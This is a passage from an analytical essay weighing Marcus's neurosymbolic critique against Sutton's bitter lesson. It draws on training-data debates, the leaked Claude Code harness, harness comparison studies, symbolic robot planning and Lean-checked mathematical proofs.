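This gap between high general ability and uneven results on particular jobs fits Marcus's description of pointillistic intelligence, but it does not confirm his diagnosis. An agent could fall short because it lacks an internal model of the situation, but also because it handles design software badly or doesn't know what its employer likes. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had solved none of the problems he had listed. On the evidence from 2026, "undeniably helped" now looks like an understatement, but none of the problems has been solved if "solved" means "made reliable".

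### Whose knowledge do LLMs use?

LLMs learn from an enormous amount of text, nearly all of which people wrote, so it may be a mistake to count their successes as evidence for Sutton, as has been done so far. Anna Rogers argues in the ICLR Blogposts essay on the "human knowledge loophole" that they may even be evidence against him.

Rogers notes that Sutton warns researchers against building in their own knowledge of a domain but gives no such warning about the data, so human knowledge can still enter through the training set. A chess or Go program can generate as many games as it needs, select what to practise, and get a correct result every time. An LLM, however, needs text that somebody has written, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Scaling an LLM therefore requires more human knowledge as well as more computation. In Rogers's view, synthetic text, which models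 write for other models to learn from, doesn't remove this dependence. It can teach a model the form of a summary, for instance, but the facts still have to come from people.

Rogers also points out that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Symbolic AI researchers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and Rogers thinks developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This easily covers common patterns, but there are many rare ones, and nobody knows which of them the model has missed. Beren Millidge makes a similar comparison in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and model answers, which he calls "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were symbolic programs that applied rules taken from specialists.

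The opposing view is that knowledge in the data differs from knowledge in the design. The blogger pytholic reads Sutton as objecting only to knowledge that constrains the solution in advance, and thinks human knowledge belongs in data and rewards. For example, nobody programmed into GPT-3 the fact that clothes stay at the dry cleaner's until someone collects them. Sutton's essay supports this reading, since he describes deep learning for speech as relying "even less on human knowledge" while learning from "huge training sets", which people also had to produce.

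One of Sutton's reasons for distrusting human knowledge helps to decide between these views. He argued that it complicates a method and makes the method less able to use extra computation. Ordinary web text doesn't do this, because the training procedure stays the same however much text there is. For years, more text and more computation together gave better models. Expert-written examples are closer to what he warned about, because people have to prepare new ones for each skill they want to improve. The loophole is therefore much wider for the expert data that companies now buy than for the text that GPT-2 learned from.

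Rogers's argument supports Marcus's belief that open-ended domains need human knowledge. But the knowledge Rogers describes comes as examples, which count as experience (e) in Marcus's formula, while Marcus had asked for explicit facts that a program can inspect and share.

### What Sutton thinks of LLMs

Sutton has left the question open. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that LLMs use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He thinks they are "in some ways" a classic case of the bitter lesson, because adding more human knowledge keeps improving them for now. But he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs another example of a knowledge-based approach that worked well for a while and was then surpassed.

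Sutton's main complaint is that LLMs learn what a person would say, not what will happen. An agent that acts in the world can make a prediction, see the result and correct itself. According to Sutton, an LLM in conversation has no goal outside the text and no feedback on whether it said the right thing, so it can't learn from what happens next. He also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee, for example, has to learn the habits of particular colleagues on the job.

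Patel argued that learning from people could provide a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is always possible in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into human knowledge. Patel was not persuaded. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he described imitation as continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it, and said he expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines. The use of reinforcement learning on LLMs since then fits Patel's view fairly well, although most deployed models still don't update their weights as they work.

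Marcus was delighted with the interview. Sutton then sent him a friendly public reply, which Marcus added to his post as an "astonishingly gracious update". Both men think that predicting text is not enough and that AI needs a model of the world. They also agree that neural networks generalise poorly, which Marcus had illustrated with his 1998 copying experiment. Sutton told Patel that nothing in the usual training procedure makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers tried things until they found a design that worked.

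But Sutton did not take back his essay. In the same interview he contrasted general methods such as search and learning with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods", and said that the general ones had "just totally won". He conceded only that the lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and needn't hold for the next seventy. He was answering Patel's question about research after AGI, so the remark gives Marcus little support.

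Sutton expressed similar views in 2026. In July he left John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed, his co-founder, called synthetic data "a big mistake".

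Sutton also repeated the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* in a talk in Shanghai that month, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He said that three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are details of one world, which an agent should discover for itself. Marcus's list of innate machinery includes places, paths and objects that persist over time, so they still disagree on this point. They also differ on world models. Sutton wants one that an agent can use to answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?", but the agent would have to learn it from its own actions, observations and rewards.

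Sutton admitted in the talk that nobody can build his proposed design yet, and that AGI might take five, ten or twenty years. The best evidence that general methods work outside closed domains comes from LLM-based agents, whose reliance on human text he distrusts. His examples of AI systems capable of "true discovery", which The Decoder reports from another speech in 2026, include AlphaGo, a program for mathematical proofs and Claude Code. All of these work on problems where the system can judge its success by a win, a valid proof or a successful run of the program. Learning from experience alone has yet to show results comparable to those of LLM-based agents on work like the freelance projects, so Marcus's objection has more force against it than against the mixture of human text, reinforcement learning and tools that companies now use.

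## Symbolic reasoning: whom do tools, program code and formal proofs support?

LLM-based agents mostly use ordinary computer programs as tools, and Marcus counts the success of these tools as evidence for symbolic reasoning, the last of his three demands. His argument for symbols is much older than these tools and goes back to the small network he trained to copy binary numbers.

### Why Marcus thinks AI needs symbols

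The network was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and afterwards it typically turned 0011 into 0010 instead of copying it. This happened because training changes each weight in proportion to the number that passes through it. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the unit that produces the last output digit learned to always give 0. The units for the other three digits learned to copy, but each unit has its own weights, so what they learned did not carry over to the last unit. Marcus found that adding layers or units made no difference.

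A program that follows the rule f(x) = x doesn't have this problem. In his 2020 paper, Marcus divides such a rule into a variable (x), an instance (such as 0011), a binding that ties the variable to the instance, and an operation that works on whatever value the variable holds. The program copies 0011 correctly even if nobody has run it on an odd number.

Marcus argues that dependable reasoning needs rules that hold for every member of a class. Neural networks tend to learn what holds near their training examples, whereas operations over variables apply to every case by design, and he knows of nothing else that does. He also thinks people have such operations. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had heard syllables in the pattern ABB, such as "la ta ta", recognised it in new syllables.

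To show that engineers must supply the operations, Marcus also needs the premise that networks cannot learn them. A small change would have fixed even his simple network. If all four digits had shared the same weights, as positions in an image do in a convolutional network, whatever the network learned about one digit would have applied to the others. Sharing weights is still a built-in assumption, but it is more general than a rule for copying, and Sutton already accepts convolution.

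### Four things called neurosymbolic

People use the word "neurosymbolic" for at least four arrangements:

- **A model that calls a symbolic tool.** An LLM writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the LLM reads the result.
- **A hand-written harness around a model.** Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is an example.
- **Symbolic machinery inside a network.** Designers fix, for example, how the network combines a word with its position in a sentence.
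- **Symbol-like processes that a network learns.** Nobody designs them, and researchers find them by examining the trained network.

Learned symbols matter most for the dispute with Sutton. If networks develop symbols on their own, Marcus could be right that intelligence needs them but wrong that people have to build them in.

There is now some evidence that LLMs develop symbolic mechanisms on their own. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues gave an LLM patterns such as ABA and ABB, much like those Marcus had played to babies. They found parts of the network that turn words into abstract variables, parts that predict the next variable, and parts that turn the predicted variable back into a word.

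McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked at how networks keep track of order. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. If it simply added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". One solution is to combine each word's vector (f) with a vector for its role (r), such as subject or object, before adding:

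representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b reshape the result. Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the paper, proposed this kind of representation in 1990 as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks develop it without being designed to. They fitted the equation to a network's internal representations, replaced those representations with the equation's output, and found that the network behaved much as before.

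This worked for seven LLMs. In one test, the researchers edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. It also worked for small networks trained to manipulate lists, including multilayer perceptrons, the type of network in Marcus's copying experiment.

These results weaken the case for building symbols in, but they don't show that learned symbols are as dependable as a program's. The equation describes how a network represents its input, not how the network then uses that representation. One of the seven LLMs was the largest version of GPT-2, the model that failed the dry cleaning example, so a model can have symbol-like structure and still reason badly.

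### o3, Grok 4 and the code interpreter

Marcus cited the use of tools as evidence for his position in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 could write Python programs and run them in a code interpreter. Marcus found that ChatGPT without code made crossword grids containing non-words such as RCRCT, while o3 with code quickly made correct ones. He also cited Apple researchers who had stopped LLMs from using code on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models failed at eight discs. Another group found that models such as o3 did much better when they could write code.

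Marcus wrote that results from the launch of Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, "seal the deal". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, extra computation in training brought diminishing returns, while adding tools raised the score sharply. But Grok 4's tools included web browsing as well as a code interpreter, so some of that gain may not have come from symbolic reasoning.

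This is good evidence against pure scaling, but it can be reconciled with Sutton's lesson. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge of crosswords or the Tower of Hanoi. It is useful in almost any domain and lets a model apply more computation to a problem, so it looks more like one of Sutton's general methods than like built-in human knowledge. Tree search in AlphaZero was similar in this respect.

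Marcus objects that OpenAI is "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". He is right about the code interpreter itself, which people supply. But when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model how and when to use tools. The model also writes the program for each problem.

The interpreter can improve reliability only so far, because it runs whatever program the LLM writes, even a wrong one. Marcus warns that LLMs write worse programs when a problem is unlike their training examples. He doubts that "bolting" an interpreter onto an LLM will lead to AGI and wants the two to be far more integrated.

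### What the leaked code of Claude Code does

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to Fortune (2026), the leak exposed around 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files, but not the model's weights. In his April post on the leak, Marcus wrote that the centre of Claude Code was "a 3,167 line kernel called print.ts", largely a big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He wrote that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic" and denied that scaling explained its success.

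Engineers who read the code describe that file differently. *Inside Claude Code*, a map of the program's architecture, shows that print.ts handles the mode in which a program rather than a person operates Claude Code. The file sorts incoming messages by type, such as requests to interrupt the current turn or switch models. Anthropic's documentation likewise describes the "print" option as the way to run Claude Code non-interactively. The 3,167 lines are a single function within the file.

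The core is in another file, query.ts, according to both *Inside Claude Code* and *Claude Code Exposed* (2026). This 1,729-line file runs a loop that sends the conversation to the model, runs whatever tools the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and starts again. The loop stops when the model requests no more tools or the session reaches a limit.

Marcus therefore chose the wrong file, but query.ts is also symbolic in his sense, because people wrote its rules for retrying failed requests and shortening long conversations. The model still makes most of the programming decisions, including what to read, what to change and when to stop. Even the procedure for coordinating several agents is an English prompt rather than code. If a loop like this makes a system neurosymbolic, the word covers almost every neural network, since ordinary code runs them all.

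### Changing the harness and keeping the model

To find out whether Claude Code's harness makes it better, one has to run the same model in different harnesses. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It compared their time horizons. An agent's time horizon is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie.

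METR also compared OpenAI's harness, Codex, with one of its own, using GPT-5. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the samples, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The tie with ReAct is striking because *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, rates Claude Code's multi-agent setup as the most sophisticated of the group. However, METR's agents worked alone, while programmers usually check on Claude Code as it works. ReAct is also a harness, so the test doesn't show what a model could do without one.

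Other comparisons show that a harness can have a larger effect than this, but that changing it does not always improve results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the harness altered the share of solved tasks by at most eight percentage points, but altered the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model. The share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant upward trend, so months of additional hand-written code did not reliably help.

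The most favourable result for Marcus comes from *Harness Effect* (2026), which compares 36 pairs of scores from public leaderboards. In 34 of them, a harness designed for the type of test beat a generic one, usually by 20 to 50 percentage points. The generic group included plain prompting, which may explain part of the gap. Together, the comparisons suggest that a model needs some way to act and receive the results, and that more elaborate code helps less predictably.

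Changing the model can also matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The adaptation added about 30 points, but most of the progress since March didn't depend on it.

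Better models may therefore need less harness, as Sutton would predict, but they will probably still need some. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) points out that three separately designed harnesses all manage memory, choose what the model sees and select skills. It takes this as a sign that any agent has to solve these problems. Even if that is right, a future model might learn to handle some of them itself.

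### A robot that plans with symbols

In Claude Code, the LLM plans and ordinary code carries out the plan. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, tested a robot with the opposite arrangement, in which a symbolic planner chooses the steps and learned controllers make the movements. They compared it with two vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

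Duggan and colleagues tested the hybrid and two VLAs on the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. They report that with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better VLA 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both VLAs failed. Training the VLAs for the task also took nearly a hundred times as much energy as training the hybrid.

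This is the kind of generalisation Marcus has asked for since 1998. But the Tower of Hanoi has a few exact rules, which suit a symbolic planner perfectly, and Marcus concedes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the system is "purpose-built". The puzzle is a closed domain by his own distinction, so success there is little evidence of how the system would do in open-ended ones. It is also weak support for the researchers' conclusion, reported in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, that LLMs and VLAs may be the wrong foundation for reliable AI.

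Two related systems need less tailoring. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) has a general vision-language model describe a scene in symbols and then searches for a plan. It beat direct planning by such a model by a wide margin in all of its own test domains. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) goes further and derives the symbolic rules from a handful of demonstrations. On the Tower of Hanoi, the purely learned systems it was compared with failed even after 500 demonstrations. Here people build in the symbolic form and the system learns the content, which requires less of people than writing down the knowledge by hand.

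### Mathematics with and without formal proof

Mathematics should suit symbols better than any other field, so it is a hard test of the view that learning alone is enough. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. Marcus counts both as neurosymbolic. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry.

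A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. So at this level a model no longer needed a formal language to find a proof. *When AI Learned to Prove* (Kumar, 2026) notes that Harmonic's system Aristotle also solved five, but wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean.

Longer proofs are harder to trust. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding filler. His remedy was the proof assistant Lean. Four months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified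 it the next day. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge had not yet written it up as a paper.

In such work, Lean can check a finished proof, however the model found it, or it can test steps during the search, and the model then uses each rejection to decide what to try next. The second use supports Marcus's view more, because the symbolic system helps produce the reasoning.

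Anthropic's earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, which is at the centre of the hypothesis, is closer to the first case. Claude wrote up its findings as a paper and two of the company's mathematicians examined them, while a Lean version was prepared in parallel. The balance is less clear for the proof of the hypothesis itself. It is hard to see how anyone could write 17 million correct lines without running Lean throughout, but that doesn't show whether Lean contributed to the main ideas or only caught mistakes in carrying them out.

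Marcus had asked about this in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not said whether the model wrote each proof in one go and then had Lean verify it, or worked back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the results might be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. Only about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That suggests the model could often write proofs without Lean, though it may still have learned from Lean in training.

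In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to things other than the LLM. He stressed Alpöge's guidance over several months and thought current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge did guide the approach, but Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he also said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's model had received most of its problems in a single prompt, so not all recent results needed a mathematician's steady guidance.

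Marcus has a stronger case with mathlib, the library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built for Lean over many years. It is the kind of explicit knowledge he asked for in 2020. Sutton's side can point out that Lean itself works like the rules of Go. It checks whether a system has succeeded but doesn't supply a method, so the system can use more computation to search and learn.

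Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Sutton used the same match as an example of the bitter lesson. The comparison is also unfair to Claude, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and complete some freelance projects. Marcus's stronger point is that Lean can confirm every line of a proof, but no program can do the same for a business plan or a medical diagnosis.
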